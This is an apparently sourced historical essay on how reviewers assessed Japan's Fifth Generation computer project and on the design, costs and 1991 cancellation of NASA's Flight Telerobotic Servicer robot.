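Stevens thought that people disagreed about the project because they did not know whether it was basic research or product development. A negative result is useful in basic research, but a development project has failed if it never leads to a product. He would have considered the project a success if it had solved a hard problem in AI or computer science, or if a company had committed to selling products based on the work. He asked whether either had happened without anyone revealing it. The theorem prover's results on quasigroups come closest to the first, but they settled questions in mathematics and made no progress on the harder problems of AI.

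Hervé Gallaire, who had led a similar laboratory for the European computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens, assessed the project in *Report on FGCS Project*. He had never believed in the grander parts of the plan, but he had expected some of the technology to be in use by the end. He found few real applications, and Japan's computer manufacturers did not seem to be building the technology into their own machines. This disappointed him because they had worked on the project as subcontractors and lent it staff. He could not tell from a distance whether ICOT had done too little to win their support.

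The manufacturers' lack of interest is the strongest economic evidence in the reports, since these companies knew the technology better than any other potential buyer. But neither Gallaire nor Bibel counted patents, products or sales, and some of the machines were very new in June 1992. Gallaire expected that when the companies began designing parallel computers, they would rely heavily on engineers trained at ICOT. That benefit would be hard to trace to the project in any company's accounts.

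During the conference, MITI announced that it would give ICOT's software away, and a reporter quoted Ross Overbeek, another Argonne scientist, in an article critical of the project. In *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, Overbeek complained that the reporter had taken him out of context. He doubted that he had used the quoted words but accepted that he had expressed the opinion behind them. He wrote that he had wanted ICOT to release the software free so that people would start using it, as they had with Unix. Although he was friendly to the project, he also thought the software could have no commercial significance until someone moved it to general-purpose machines.

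### Special hardware

According to Shapiro, the workshop's speakers all seemed to agree that ICOT's software had less impact because it ran only on special machines. Most also thought the hardware mattered less in the long term, and some called the heavy investment in it a mistake. Warren reported that advanced RISC processors, which are ordinary chips built around a small set of simple, fast instructions, already equalled or beat the project's PSI workstations. Clark made the same comparison with Prolog on $5,000 workstations, which also came with all the familiar Unix tools. He asked whether ICOT had really needed to build five models of the Parallel Inference Machine.

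The underlying difficulty was timing. In the history that Kahaner reprints, Furukawa estimated that the number of circuits on a chip quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors get faster at the same rate, a special design that is four times as fast as current ones but takes three years to build will have no advantage when it is finished. To stay ahead, its designers would have to replace it as often as the big chip makers replaced their own products, with far fewer customers to share the cost.

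Bibel accepted that this could happen but still expected machines designed for logic to become crucial eventually. The KLIC figures from the following year are evidence against his view, at least for the period of the project, because ordinary workstation processors ran KL1 several times as fast as ICOT's own processors. Warren had gone further and suggested that commercial machines with many processors might come close to matching a whole PIM. This was a guess in 1992, because nobody had yet moved the software to such machines.

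The special machines also discouraged outside partners. Warren gave the example of Britain, where industry had to pay half the cost of any research the government supported. He thought British companies were unlikely to pay for work that depended on custom hardware.

Tick saw some benefit in the machines because the project gave Japanese manufacturers experience in designing microprocessors, which they had little of in 1982. He conceded that they could presumably have learned the same skills by designing a more conventional chip.

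### Applications without customers

The applications disappointed several reviewers, for different reasons. Shapiro wrote that ICOT's programs showed its approach was practical but not that it was superior. He blamed this partly on lack of time, but mainly on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed the programs. He thought the people who need a program should develop it where they will use it. Overbeek thought ICOT had built too many demonstrations and put too little effort into making each application as good as possible. Michard believed other groups had done similar work on ordinary computers.

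ICOT's applications came late for practical reasons, beyond any neglect of its users. Gilles Kahn noted in *FGCS Assessment* that very few applications of logic programming existed when the project began, so ICOT had to create its own. It also had to finish the machines and the operating system before it could run large programs on them. Bibel thought it shortsighted to complain about the delay, because nobody could demonstrate the approach without the machines.

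But a customer would have given the project what it lacked, an existing way of doing the job to compare with the new one. Gallaire suggested a payroll package. Payroll rules change and vary between employers, so a program that stored them separately might be easier to adapt. ICOT could then have compared the cost of writing, maintaining and running it with the cost of an ordinary payroll program. A customer who paid for both would soon have found out whether the special machine was worth its price.

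Shapiro proposed that ICOT give research groups around the world about ¥10 million a year each to develop applications they themselves wanted. Fifty such grants would have cost ¥500 million a year, roughly a tenth of the project's average annual budget. He expected a much higher return from these grants than from any team inside ICOT. Stevens concluded more broadly that government-supported industrial consortia may be unable to "read the market" many years ahead, so their joint projects should probably be short.

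### The choice of language

The reviewers also disagreed about the choice of KL1. Warren objected mainly that programmers had to organise the parallel work themselves, as in the search for Ann's grandchild. He wanted them to write the short Prolog rule and let the system divide the search among the processors.

He thought KL1's extra work would be worthwhile only for problems that needed enormous amounts of computing. But for those problems, a sensible programmer would first write the fastest possible single-processor program in a language close to the hardware. That left few problems for which KL1 was the natural choice. Warren judged KL1 too low-level for most users and too high-level to serve as a foundation for other languages.

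His own group was developing a rival system, Andorra-I, which combined Prolog's search with the main features of KL1, so he had an interest in this argument. Clark had the opposite interest but came to agree that a language of the Andorra type would be a better starting point in 1992. He still defended ICOT's original decision because, when ICOT made it, no other logic language that could run efficiently on many processors could express the communicating tasks of an operating system.

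Kahn explained why it was hard to combine search with parallelism. A parallel system sends work to distant processors, but a search may reveal at any moment that some of that work is useless and must stop. A design that tries to do both is likely to neglect one, and he thought ICOT had favoured parallelism.

Clark's concession makes this criticism credible, but it is much less certain that another language would have brought the project more users. Andorra-I was still a research system, and Gallaire thought it too early to know whether such systems would work on truly large problems.

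### No learning from data

Today an obvious explanation for the project's disappointing results is that its programs relied on knowledge people had written down, but none of the reviewers named here gave this as a cause. Kahn came closest when he considered why the market for AI had grown less than investors hoped. He concluded that the limiting factor was people's ability to describe enough new problems well enough for a computer to solve them, rather than hardware or software. If he was right, a machine a thousand times as fast would still have needed someone to write its rules, as ICOT's legal program did.

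ICOT's researchers studied ways of deriving rules from examples, but they built the project around logic. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven argued that they had no alternative at the time, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". His point is fair as far as useful products are concerned, since Hopfield's computer could not handle even 100 nodes in 1982. If the planners made a mistake, it was therefore hard to avoid. They could have funded more small experiments with learning, but this would not have given them a working substitute for knowledge engineering.

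By 1992 MITI was already planning a successor, Real World Computing. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황, 1992), a Korean review of the Fifth Generation project's merits and faults, reports that a committee met in Japan on 19 and 20 May to set up the new project and discuss the next ten years of research. Treleaven, who had read the plans for it, thought that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout the Fifth Generation plan would make the two almost identical.

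### Staff and schedule

Warren considered the three-year loans of staff from member companies a handicap, because the staff had little continuity and ICOT, as he understood it, could not choose most of them. Bibel called the arrangement "extremely clever", because it exposed hundreds of young people to advanced research and then sent them back to companies and universities. Both could be right, since rotation may have slowed the project while benefiting the companies, but neither reviewer measured either effect. ICOT's scientific leaders mostly stayed throughout, which must have reduced the damage.

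Warren also objected to the fixed schedule. MITI had set out the stages, milestones and machines in advance, as if for an industrial product, and he thought this had prevented the changes of direction that research usually needs. Bibel, by contrast, admired the project for keeping to its long-term goals. The project did change in some ways, as ICOT abandoned Prolog as the basis for its parallel machines and MITI added an eleventh year. But ICOT kept building special processors while ordinary ones caught up, the decision that a more flexible plan would have been most likely to change.

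### Expectations

Nearly everyone who discussed the project's reputation thought the public had expected too much. Warren said the first announcement had raised hopes the project could never have satisfied. Bibel wrote that the original report had included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public mistook this vision for the project's final targets.

Bibel's defence is only partly convincing. The 1981 report set numerical targets for translation, speech and Go, so it was more than a vision, and readers were right to take a 100,000-word translation system as one of the project's goals. But the committee's formal proposal at the end of that year was much narrower, and ICOT came close to fulfilling it. Much of the difference between the friendly and hostile verdicts comes from which of the two documents people had in mind.

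Inflated expectations can explain why people called the project a failure. But manufacturers had helped to plan it and knew what ICOT was building, so the special hardware and the lack of customers better explain why they ignored its technology.

### The project as research

The case for the project rests mainly on people and ideas. Tick thought critics had overlooked that it trained a generation of computer scientists. ICOT gave engineers from rival companies a place to work together, connected them to universities and foreign researchers by email, and expected them to publish. By his account, it produced unusually many PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, and several of its members became professors. Some changed employers, although Japanese companies then expected people to stay for life. Tick had seen much of this first-hand, but he called his conclusions unsubstantiated. He also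 wondered whether creating such connections required a national project of this size.

The project probably had larger effects abroad than its planners intended. Clark believed that Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT programme would almost certainly not have started without it, or would have received much less money. He also credited it with the creation of MCC, a research consortium of American companies, and of similar institutes in Europe. Treleaven, who advised the European Commission on industrial policy, wrote that collaboration between companies and universities became the standard form of publicly funded computing research in Europe as a result. Several reviewers gave the same account, so the influence was probably real. But much of it came from fear of Japanese competition, which governments felt years before ICOT had any results.

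The languages were a more direct achievement. Warren objected to KL1 but called Guarded Horn Clauses the most elegant language of its kind and used its central idea in Andorra-I. Overbeek saw related ideas in Strand and PCN, two parallel programming systems developed in Europe and America. These examples suggest that the languages influenced specialists in parallel and logic programming, a much smaller group than the users the planners had hoped for in 1981.

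The reviewers agreed that the software needed to run on ordinary computers and have a team to maintain it. ICOT made the first possible with KLIC. Kahn warned that researchers consider software dead if it has not changed for 18 months. Michard suggested guaranteeing a team for about ten years, but MITI paid for two years. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, ICOT closed in March 1995.

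## The Flight Telerobotic Servicer: what Congress ordered and NASA designed

The Flight Telerobotic Servicer (FTS) started with a letter from Congress, whereas the Fifth Generation project grew out of years of committee work. On 17 June 1986 the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget wrote to NASA administrator James Fletcher, complaining that the agency had not followed its wishes on automation and robotics. NASA had agreed on Canada's part in the space station that March, and the subcommittee thought it would be "a deep loss to this nation" to give up the benefits for American industry simply to secure international participation.

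NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1992) reprints the letter's six requirements. The subcommittee wanted a robot with two arms that could work together, force and position sensors, and several stereo cameras. An astronaut would control its movements from a distance (teleoperation). By about 1997 NASA was to add a sense of touch, colour vision, voice understanding, a natural-language interface and on-line task planning, in which the robot would work out the steps of a job while doing it. The first version had to be ready by the launch of the station's second section, after shuttle test flights between 1990 and 1992.

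Much of the technology for the first version already existed, since operators used remotely controlled arms in nuclear plants and under the sea. The later features were research problems. JIPDEC had set numerical targets for speech and language, but the subcommittee gave a date without specifying a vocabulary size, an error rate or any task that the robot had to do alone. A robot that recognised only 20 spoken commands could therefore have met the requirement for voice understanding.

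NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland ran the project. Andary, Halterman and colleagues report in *The Flight Telerobotic Servicer (FTS)* that Grumman and Martin Marietta first produced competing preliminary designs. In April 1989 NASA selected Martin Marietta to negotiate a contract to design the robot in detail and build it. (NASA's 1992 report dates the contract to May 1987, which is probably a mistake, because the companies did not submit their proposals until January 1989.) NASA planned to test the basic technology on a shuttle flight, Development Test Flight 1 (DTF-1), and a nearly final robot on a second flight, before sending the operational robot to the space station.

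### Arms, leg and hand controllers

The robot had a body with two arms and one leg. Each arm was about five feet (1.5 metres) long and had seven joints: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. The leg had five joints and ended in a clamp, which gripped a fixture at the worksite and could plug the robot into the station's power, data and video lines. The robot needed the leg because a weightless machine that pushes on a bolt also pushes itself away. With its joints locked, the leg passed the force into the station's structure.

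These were the main requirements for each arm, according to Andary and colleagues and to Chladek and Craver, in *Robotic Technologies of the Flight Telerobotic Servicer (FTS) Including Fault Tolerance*:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Force at the tip | 20 pounds (89 newtons), anywhere within reach |
| Speed without a load | At least 24 inches (61 cm) a second |
| Heaviest object to be moved in orbit | 1,200 pounds (540 kg) |
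| Accuracy | Within 1 inch (25 mm) |
| Repeatability | Within 0.005 inch (0.13 mm) |
| Smallest controlled movement | 0.001 inch (0.025 mm) |

The accuracy figure and the two below it measure different things. If a computer sends the tip of the arm to a bolt at known coordinates, the tip may stop almost an inch away. If the computer sends it there again, it will stop within 0.005 inch of where it stopped before. An astronaut watching through a camera on the robot's wrist can then correct the error by moving the tip towards the bolt in steps of 0.001 inch. A robot working alone would need software to find the bolt in the camera picture and measure the remaining distance.

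Such small steps were hard to achieve because moving the end of a five-foot arm by 0.001 inch requires turning the shoulder by only about 1/377,000 of a full circle. A supplier, Aerospace Controls Corporation, developed a new joint position sensor that divided the circle into about 4.2 million parts. Temperature changes disturbed its readings, but always in the same way, so engineers could correct the errors in software.

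The astronaut steered each of the robot's arms with a hand controller, a small jointed arm with a grip at its end. The robot's arm followed the grip's movements, and when its tool met resistance, motors in the controller pushed back against the astronaut's hand. This feedback, called force reflection, lets an operator feel that a peg has caught on the edge of a hole before seeing it on a screen. Martin Marietta based the controller on a model that operators had used in nuclear and undersea work since 1980. The controller had six joints and the robot's arm had seven, so the operator set one shoulder joint to suit the task and the computers moved the other six.

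Andary and colleagues wanted the robot to reduce the time astronauts spent outside the station. One job under study was to attach equipment pallets, large table-like structures, to the station's frame during the three hours that astronauts needed to prepare for a spacewalk. An astronaut would have to operate the robot from the shuttle or the station, because the round-trip radio delay was too long for an operator on the ground to feel what the arm was touching.

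### One control cycle

Force reflection works only if the operator feels a contact almost as soon as the arm makes it. Andary and colleagues put the minimum at 50 updates a second, which left 20 milliseconds for a complete cycle. An empty arm at full speed moves about half an inch in that time.

Suppose an astronaut pushes the grip forward to plug in a connector. In each cycle, the system carries out these steps:

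1. Sensors in the hand controller measure the positions of its joints.
2. The software interprets the measurements as a new position for the robot's tool or, in another mode, as a speed.
3. It expresses the command as a position and orientation in space.
4. It calculates the angle that each joint of the arm must take to put the tool there.
5. It sends these angles to the joint controllers, small computers that drive the motors.
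6. A sensor between the wrist and the tool measures the force and twist of the connector against its socket.
7. The software converts these measurements into the hand controller's coordinates and scales them to suit a human hand.
8. Motors in the hand controller push back.

The fourth step, inverse kinematics, is a geometry problem. If an arm moves in only two dimensions, its upper arm and forearm are each 30 inches long, and the target is 30 inches from the shoulder, then the two segments and the line from shoulder to target form an equilateral triangle, so the angle inside the elbow must be 60 degrees. The robot's arm moved in three dimensions and also had to point the tool the right way, which makes the geometry much more complicated. Its designers made three neighbouring joints bend in the same plane so that the computer could still use a direct formula instead of repeated approximation.

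The planned station robot had processing power of about 40 million instructions per second. Andary and colleagues spread this over 16 joint controllers and four larger computers, all using processors from the Intel 80386 family, also used in desktop computers at the time. They reserved 10 of the 20 milliseconds for sending data between the hand controller and the arm. That left 10 for calculation, during which all the processors together could carry out at most 400,000 instructions. The true limit was lower, since each joint controller had its own work and two of the larger computers were in the robot's storage equipment.

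A few calculations ran outside this cycle. A circuit in each joint corrected the motor's torque 1,500 times a second. The system also predicted how the arm's weight distribution and load would disturb each joint, because the arm might carry nothing or half a tonne. Chladek and Craver report that the computers updated the figures behind this prediction only every 200 milliseconds, or once every ten cycles, to balance accuracy against the amount of calculation.

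In early tests on machines as fast as the flight computers, the control software finished within its allotted 10 milliseconds with some time to spare. Andary and colleagues were more worried that other traffic on the station's shared data network might delay the robot's messages, and they considered giving the robot its own line.

### Protection against two failures

Factories deal with dangerous robots mostly by keeping people away from them. NASA could not do this on a shuttle, where a runaway arm might damage the spacecraft that had to bring the crew home. Its rules required a payload to be "two-fault tolerant" against catastrophic hazards, meaning that the crew and shuttle had to remain safe after any two failures. In practice the designers needed three separate protections against each hazard. Chladek and Craver list them for DTF-1, including these:

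| Hazard | First protection | Second protection | Third protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits something | The operator and main computer avoid commanding it | Software checks boundaries around the arm | A separate safety computer repeats the check |
| The gripper drops an object | A switch must supply power to its brakes | A laptop command must release one brake | A switch on the hand controller must release the other |
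| The arm pushes too hard | Normal control limits the force | Software checks one channel of the wrist sensor | Software checks a second channel |
| The arm will not fold away for landing | The operator uses normal or backup controls | The shuttle's own arm throws the robot overboard | Astronauts go outside to fold or remove the arm |

The boundary check used a very simple model of the surroundings. Engineers defined flat planes in advance around areas the arm must not enter, and the software stopped the arm if it seemed about to cross one. The software did not have to recognise what lay behind a plane, so the method was fast and engineers could test it thoroughly. But the planes would not have protected an object that had drifted out of its expected place.

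An emergency shutdown system checked commands before the arm carried them out, then checked the arm's measured positions, speeds and torques, and repeated the most important checks on separate computers. For a mild problem, such as a command that crossed a warning boundary, the system made the arm hold its position. For a serious one, it cut power to the motors, and springs then closed the brakes. An electronic circuit could trigger this shutdown in 11 milliseconds, while shutdowns that depended on software checks usually took 30 to 206. At 24 inches a second, an arm travels about a quarter of an inch in 11 milliseconds and nearly five inches in 206.

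If the computers failed, the astronaut could bypass them and drive one joint at a time through separate wiring. In this mode a joint needed to deliver only a tenth of its normal torque and turn at half a degree a second, so a quarter turn could take three minutes. That was enough to fold the arm away but not to continue the mission, so Chladek and Craver call the system fail-safe but not "fail-operational". A few failures, such as a seized bearing, could still defeat both the normal and the backup controls, leaving the crew to remove the arm or jettison the robot.

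NASA called safety the single largest factor in the design. Shattuck and Lowrie (1992), in *Flight telerobotic servicer legacy*, likewise considered safety and reliability the critical influences on the system's architecture. Chladek and Craver agree, but they cite Shattuck and Lowrie, so their judgement is not independent. The hardware is better evidence of safety's influence. Duplicate circuits added so many wires to the arm that some joints had to accommodate more than 500 conductors, in a flexible cable of up to 34 layers. The two brakes made the gripper larger and more complicated.

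Safety requirements also slowed the control cycle. To prevent the arm from pushing too hard, the computers had to check for runaway joints in every cycle, before the astronaut could feel the result. NASA reported in 1992 that the system had missed its 20-millisecond target, but did not say how long a cycle took. It blamed the safety requirements combined with traffic on the data network and the limited speed of the computers. The favourable tests of 1989 had covered the control calculations and may not have included all of these checks.

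Engineers were evaluating a remedy called pipelining, in which the system starts processing a new measurement before it has finished with the previous one. This allows more updates each second, but it does not shorten the delay between a movement of the operator's hand and the robot's response. Faster processors would have shortened that delay by finishing the calculations and checks sooner, although the network delays would have remained. The shortage of computing power affected how the robot felt to its operator, but had little to do with whether it could make decisions on its own.

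### NASREM

NASA expected the robot's independence to grow through additions to its software. The framework for this was the NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model, or NASREM, which the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) adapted largely from its control system for an automated machine shop. Albus, McCain and Lumia (1989), in *NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model for Telerobot Control System Architecture (NASREM)*, divided control into six levels. Each level breaks its orders into smaller ones for the level below. The times here come from their example of a possible system:

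| Level | Work | How far ahead it plans |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Mission | Sets priorities and assigns satellites to service bays | More than 1 hour |
| 5. Service bay | Schedules the work of robots, astronauts and other equipment | More than 10 minutes |
| 4. Task | Breaks a job on one object into movements | 30 seconds |
| 3. Elemental move | Finds a path clear of obstacles | 2 seconds |
| 2. Primitive | Turns the path into smooth motion, allowing for inertia | 0.3 seconds |
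| 1. Servo | Calculates joint angles and controls the motors | 0.015 seconds |

If an operator orders the robot to remove a faulty electronics module, the task level divides the job into approaching the module, gripping it and pulling it out. For the approach, the elemental-move level chooses a series of arm positions that avoid the surrounding equipment. The primitive level calculates a smooth motion through these positions, and the servo level turns the joints.

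Every level has a planner, a model of the surroundings, and software that processes the sensors' measurements. The planner proposes several series of actions, the model predicts the result of each, and the planner selects the series with the best score. The model also predicts what the sensors should detect. If the module is two inches from its expected position, the sensor software detects the difference and updates the model, and the planner can change the plan.

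A person can take over at any level. At the servo level, the astronaut moves the arm directly with a hand controller. At higher levels, the astronaut can indicate a safe path and leave the motion to the computer, or name an object and a task. NASA could therefore start with teleoperation and add higher levels later without rewriting the lower ones. Andary and colleagues planned to include the first four levels in the station robot's software.

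NASREM was a sensible way to organise the software, but most of the difficult software still had to be invented. It defined what each part should do and how the parts should exchange information. It did not provide a reliable way to recognise a module in a camera picture under the harsh light and deep shadows of orbit. This hardly mattered at the servo level, where sensors in the joints supplied nearly everything the software needed. A planner at the task level needed data on which objects were present, where they were and how they were attached. The robot's original vision system was closed-circuit television, so only a person watching the screen could get this information from it.

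Chladek and Craver, writing after the programme's cancellation, report that development had concentrated on the servo level. Engineers had added software at the primitive level that moved the arm from one point to another. They had left for later the levels that would have planned around obstacles and divided jobs into steps.

### How much of it was AI

The design of the FTS's control architecture, NASREM, drew heavily on AI. Albus and colleagues wrote that it incorporated hierarchical planning, expert systems and image analysis using stored models, and that it had room for learning systems. The people building the robot were more cautious. Andary and Bradford (1991), in *The flight telerobotic servicer and technology transfer*, wrote that the state of space technology and the general nature of the robot's tasks required it to work mainly by teleoperation. They treated computer vision and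 automatic planning as possible improvements.

Ronald Lumia, one of NASREM's designers, pointed out in *Short-Term Evolution for the Flight Telerobotic Servicer* (1990) that nobody could arrange the surroundings of a space station as methodically as a factory floor. He considered unrestricted path planning, with the image processing it required, "still beyond the state of the art", so he looked for smaller parts of the work that NASA could automate first.

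Goddard's planners had already written step-by-step scripts for several typical jobs. The script for installing radiator panels had 17 main steps. Lumia used a count of the actions that recurred in these scripts. The most common were turning the body towards the work, moving the arms close to it, attaching and detaching. The central part of each job, such as driving a particular bolt, varied too much between jobs to be a good early candidate.

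For the common actions, he suggested engineering shortcuts. An astronaut might touch a target on a video screen, and the robot would move its arm there. A sensor and a specially designed target could then help it line up a tool. These methods would have spared the operator tedious work without requiring the robot to understand a scene. But people would still have had to prepare the worksite and choose the target, so the robot would have been far less independent than the one Congress wanted by 1997.

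The FTS project also had little control over whether the more ambitious methods would be ready by the deadline for autonomy. According to Lumia, it did not directly sponsor technology programmes. It relied on two other parts of NASA for new telerobotic technology, and would test promising results at Goddard before adapting them for flight.

The first test flight, DTF-1, would not have settled much about AI either. *The Development Test Flight of the Flight Telerobotic Servicer*, by Andary, Spidaliere and Sosnay, describes a 16-hour programme of 12 tasks for a robot with only one arm. In many of the performance tests, a computer would automatically send prepared commands to the joints and record the response. For the practical demonstrations, an astronaut would use the hand controller to put a peg into holes of four sizes, trace shapes on a board, undo a fluid connector and partly detach a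 piece of the station's frame. The design for the station had included voice commands for the cameras, so that the operator could keep both hands on the controllers, but on DTF-1 the operator would use a keyboard.

The DTF-1 flight would have given NASA valuable measurements of the arm in weightlessness and of the operator's fatigue, but almost no evidence about whether a robot could recognise an unfamiliar fault or plan a repair. NASA did not get even the measurements, because DTF-1 lost its funding in September 1991 (Andary, Hewitt and colleagues, 1992, *Characteristics and requirements of robotic manipulators for space operations*).

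The FTS was therefore mainly a teleoperated robot with some automatic control, and NASA never carried out its plan for AI. Nobody tried the AI methods of the 1980s on this robot, so its cancellation is not evidence that they failed in space. Lumia's assessment is better evidence about those methods, because he was helping to plan the robot's autonomy and still thought that the most important ingredients of that autonomy were not ready.

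The plan for autonomy nevertheless affected the machine that engineers had to build. Chladek and Craver thought NASA set such demanding requirements partly to avoid limiting what the robot might do later, and that many of them greatly affected the arm's cost and schedule. They recommended that future designers first analyse the tasks a robot would perform, and weigh each capability's value against the difficulty of developing it.

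## Why the Flight Telerobotic Servicer was cancelled

In September 1987, fifteen months after Congress ordered the robot, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California published *The Space Station Assembly Phase* (Smith, Gyamfi and colleagues, 1987). The study concluded that the robot could pay for itself, mainly by reducing the number of expensive shuttle flights. Over the next four years the station changed so much that most of this argument no longer applied, and NASA ended the programme before the first test flight.

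### The case for the robot in 1987

NASA then expected to assemble the station over 30 shuttle flights in four years. Until the station could house a permanent crew, astronauts would have to build it during shuttle visits of about a week, with a limit of 24 hours of spacewalking per flight. Smith and colleagues listed the jobs involved in assembling the station, maintaining it and setting up its experiments. They worked out which of these a fairly simple two-armed robot could do, and calculated that it would save 385 to 413 hours of spacewalking in total.

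Even at $45,000 an hour, the highest price in the study, the 413 hours were worth less than $19 million. But on five of the early flights the work would take more than 24 hours. NASA would have to add flights to finish it, and each added flight could cost around $150 million.

The number of extra flights depended on how easily NASA could move work from one flight to another. Suppose each flight allows 24 hours of spacewalking and the third flight needs 28. NASA adds a flight for the remaining four hours, which leaves 20 to spare. If the eighth flight has six hours more work than it can handle, planners may be able to fit that work into the spare time. If they cannot, NASA has to add another flight. The robot was therefore worth more when the schedule was rigid. In their main example, Smith and colleagues assumed a rigid schedule for the first five flights and a flexible one after that.

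Smith and colleagues estimated that the robot would cost $277 million to $304 million in 1987 prices. If a shuttle flight cost $150 million, the robot would break even at $292 million, near the middle of that range. Each dollar cut from the robot's cost would add about 75 cents to the net saving. They attributed the 25-cent difference to the "discounted delivery cost". Discounting treats future money as worth less than money today, and at the study's rate of 10 per cent a year, a dollar spent in three years counts as about 75 cents.

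Applying the 75-cent rule to the various estimates of the robot's cost gives these results:

| Cost of the robot | Origin of the figure | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| $232 million | NASA | $45 million |
| $277 million | JPL, low | $11 million |
| $292 million | Break-even point | Nil |
| $304 million | JPL, high | Loss of $9 million |
| $340 million | National Research Council | Loss of $36 million |

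An increase of little more than 5 per cent in JPL's low estimate would have removed the saving, and the estimate left out spare parts and any costs outside the main contract. However, Smith and colleagues considered their analysis conservative because they counted no benefits from safety, new technology or using the robot after assembly.

A robot was also only one way to reduce spacewalking. In the study's second volume, Smith and colleagues listed others: frames and cables that unfold by themselves, parts that break less often, equipment placed inside the station, and larger launch vehicles. In 1986, a NASA task force had already chosen self-unfolding cables and pipes over the robot because nobody had ever used a robot to assemble anything in orbit. The task force also followed a rule that no part of the station should go up before it was needed. NASA had given the robot few definite jobs,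 so it was hard to show when, or whether, the station would need it.

Smith and colleagues also warned that the programme's goals conflicted. Saving money on the station required a simple, reliable robot that worked from the start, but Congress also wanted NASA to help American industry, which meant trying out advanced technology that would be riskier and need more maintenance. They thought managers who did not trust the robot might use it only for demonstrations and optional jobs.

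### Contract, cost and delays

Early in 1989 the Bush administration briefly tried to commercialize the project. According to *Flight Telerobotic Servicer* (Lindroos, 2001), the contractors objected because the robot had no commercial customers. NASA then went ahead with public money and in May 1989 awarded Martin Marietta a $297 million development contract.

The contract was close to JPL's break-even point, but Lindroos does not say which year's prices the $297 million figure uses. If it is in 1987 prices, JPL's method gives a loss of about $4 million. If it is in 1989 prices and inflation was about 4 per cent a year, the contract was worth some $275 million in 1987 prices, and the method gives a saving of about $13 million. Either way, the comparison is rough because the contract and JPL's estimate may have covered different work.

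NASA's advisory committee visited the contractor, Martin Marietta, in February 1991 and found an overrun of up to 25 per cent of the allocated budget. The committee blamed the overrun partly on changes in the requirements and a lack of specifications. It also praised Martin Marietta for reorganising the project's management, "though a little late". A 25 per cent overrun on JPL's low estimate would raise the cost to $346 million and turn the $11 million saving into a loss of about $41 million.

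The date of the first test flight, DTF-1, also kept moving:

| Time of the plan | Date for DTF-1 |
|---|---|
| 1989 | August 1991 |
| Before the design review of autumn 1990 | December 1991 |
| After that review | December 1992 |
| Early 1991 | Some time in 1993 |
| September 1991 | Flight hardware due in June 1993, with launch to follow |

The flight had therefore slipped by at least 22 months in the 29 months since NASA selected Martin Marietta. The test had also shrunk. In 1989 Andary and colleagues described a robot with two arms and an astronaut using two hand controllers, but in their later paper on the flight they described only one arm and one hand controller.

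Some of the delay had technical causes. Simulations showed that the arm could become unstable when it touched objects of very different stiffness. A small movement changes the force much more against rigid metal than against something soft, so a controller set for soft objects may overcorrect on metal and make the arm shake. The engineers' solution was to match the strength of the controller's response to the stiffness involved in each task. The team also could not assemble the arm until it had designed, built and installed the circuit boards that drove the motors.

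NASA described most of the technical problems as minor and typical of a development project. The project also needed a new timetable to match its expected funding when it moved to another part of NASA in early 1991. NASA does not say how much of the delay came from technical problems and how much came from funding.

### The station redesign

The station was in much greater financial trouble. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reviewed the program's history just as NASA was redesigning the station. GAO (1991) found that the estimated direct cost had risen from $8 billion in 1984 to $12.3 billion, in constant prices, for a somewhat less capable station. NASA had also delayed the end of assembly from 1994 to 1999. With ground facilities, staff, shuttle flights, operations and inflation included, the total came to $38.3 billion.

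In autumn 1990 Congress ordered NASA to redesign the station as a series of stages that could each work without the next. It also capped the station's budget at $2.6 billion a year and limited its growth to 10 per cent a year. Starting from $1.9 billion in fiscal 1991, these limits allowed roughly $2.1 billion, $2.3 billion, $2.5 billion and $2.6 billion in the next four years. The five-year total of $11.4 billion was $2.4 billion less than NASA had requested. NASA's advisory committee reports a cut of $8 billion over five years, probably because it started from an earlier plan with a larger budget.

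The new design removed the robot's main job. Under the old plan, astronauts would have built the station's frame in orbit with the robot's help. Under the new one, workers would assemble large sections on the ground, with much of the equipment already attached, and the shuttle would carry them up. The advisory committee called this "a sound step". But Smith and colleagues had considered assembling the frame among the tasks most suitable for the robot, and most of the spacewalking time the robot would have saved was on flights that installed parts of the frame. Without that work, the robot could avoid fewer extra shuttle flights, and its financial case had been based on avoiding them.

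Maintenance remained, and JPL had expected it to take more than half of all spacewalking time during the assembly period. NASA's advisory committee doubted that astronauts could manage it without robots. But Canada was already developing the Special Purpose Dexterous Manipulator, which also had two arms with seven joints each. The manipulator, due to launch in March 1997, was part of a robotic system on which Canada was spending $1.2 billion. NASA gave the station's dexterous robotic work to the Canadian manipulator and redesigned replaceable equipment so that either a robot or an astronaut could handle it. By the end of the exercise, the plans for the station no longer included the FTS or the sockets it would have plugged into.

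NASA cancelled the robot for reasons other than poor test results. In the last months of 1990, the project's staff checked it against the assembly tasks then assigned to it, using detailed scripts, computer simulations and tests on real equipment. They judged every task to be well within its abilities. From ground tests with other robotic arms, NASA estimated that the robot and Canada's large station arm could together replace a unit of the power system in 50 minutes. The staff wanted the robot to fly, and no ground test could fully reproduce work in orbit, but these results show that they still expected it to work.

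### The end of the programme

In January 1991 NASA moved the FTS from the station programme to its technology office. It now planned to fly DTF-1 as an experiment that would help the development of future space robots. NASA's advisory committee wanted the flight to go ahead unchanged, followed by a new robot for the station or another mission. The committee warned that American work on space robotics was close to collapse and that NASA would come to depend on foreign machines.

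Congress was divided over the robot it had ordered five years earlier. NASA asked for $55 million for the next year. As NASA later recounted, the House science committee proposed cutting $40 million from this request because the robot had lost its place on the station and "the program is no longer needed". The Senate commerce committee wanted to fund it in full because it considered telerobotics essential to future missions. The two sides agreed to authorise $15 million for telerobotics research, the amount the House cut would have left. The legislators who controlled spending then set aside only $10 million, for "advanced competitive robotics designs".

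NASA terminated most of the programme in September 1991 and told the project to save the most useful hardware and software. At that point DTF-1 stood as follows, according to NASA:

| Part of the work | Share complete |
|---|---|
| DTF-1 as a whole | Over 71 per cent |
| Formal design | 95 per cent |
| Subcontractors' work | 85 per cent |
| Software design | 100 per cent |
| Software code | 40 per cent |

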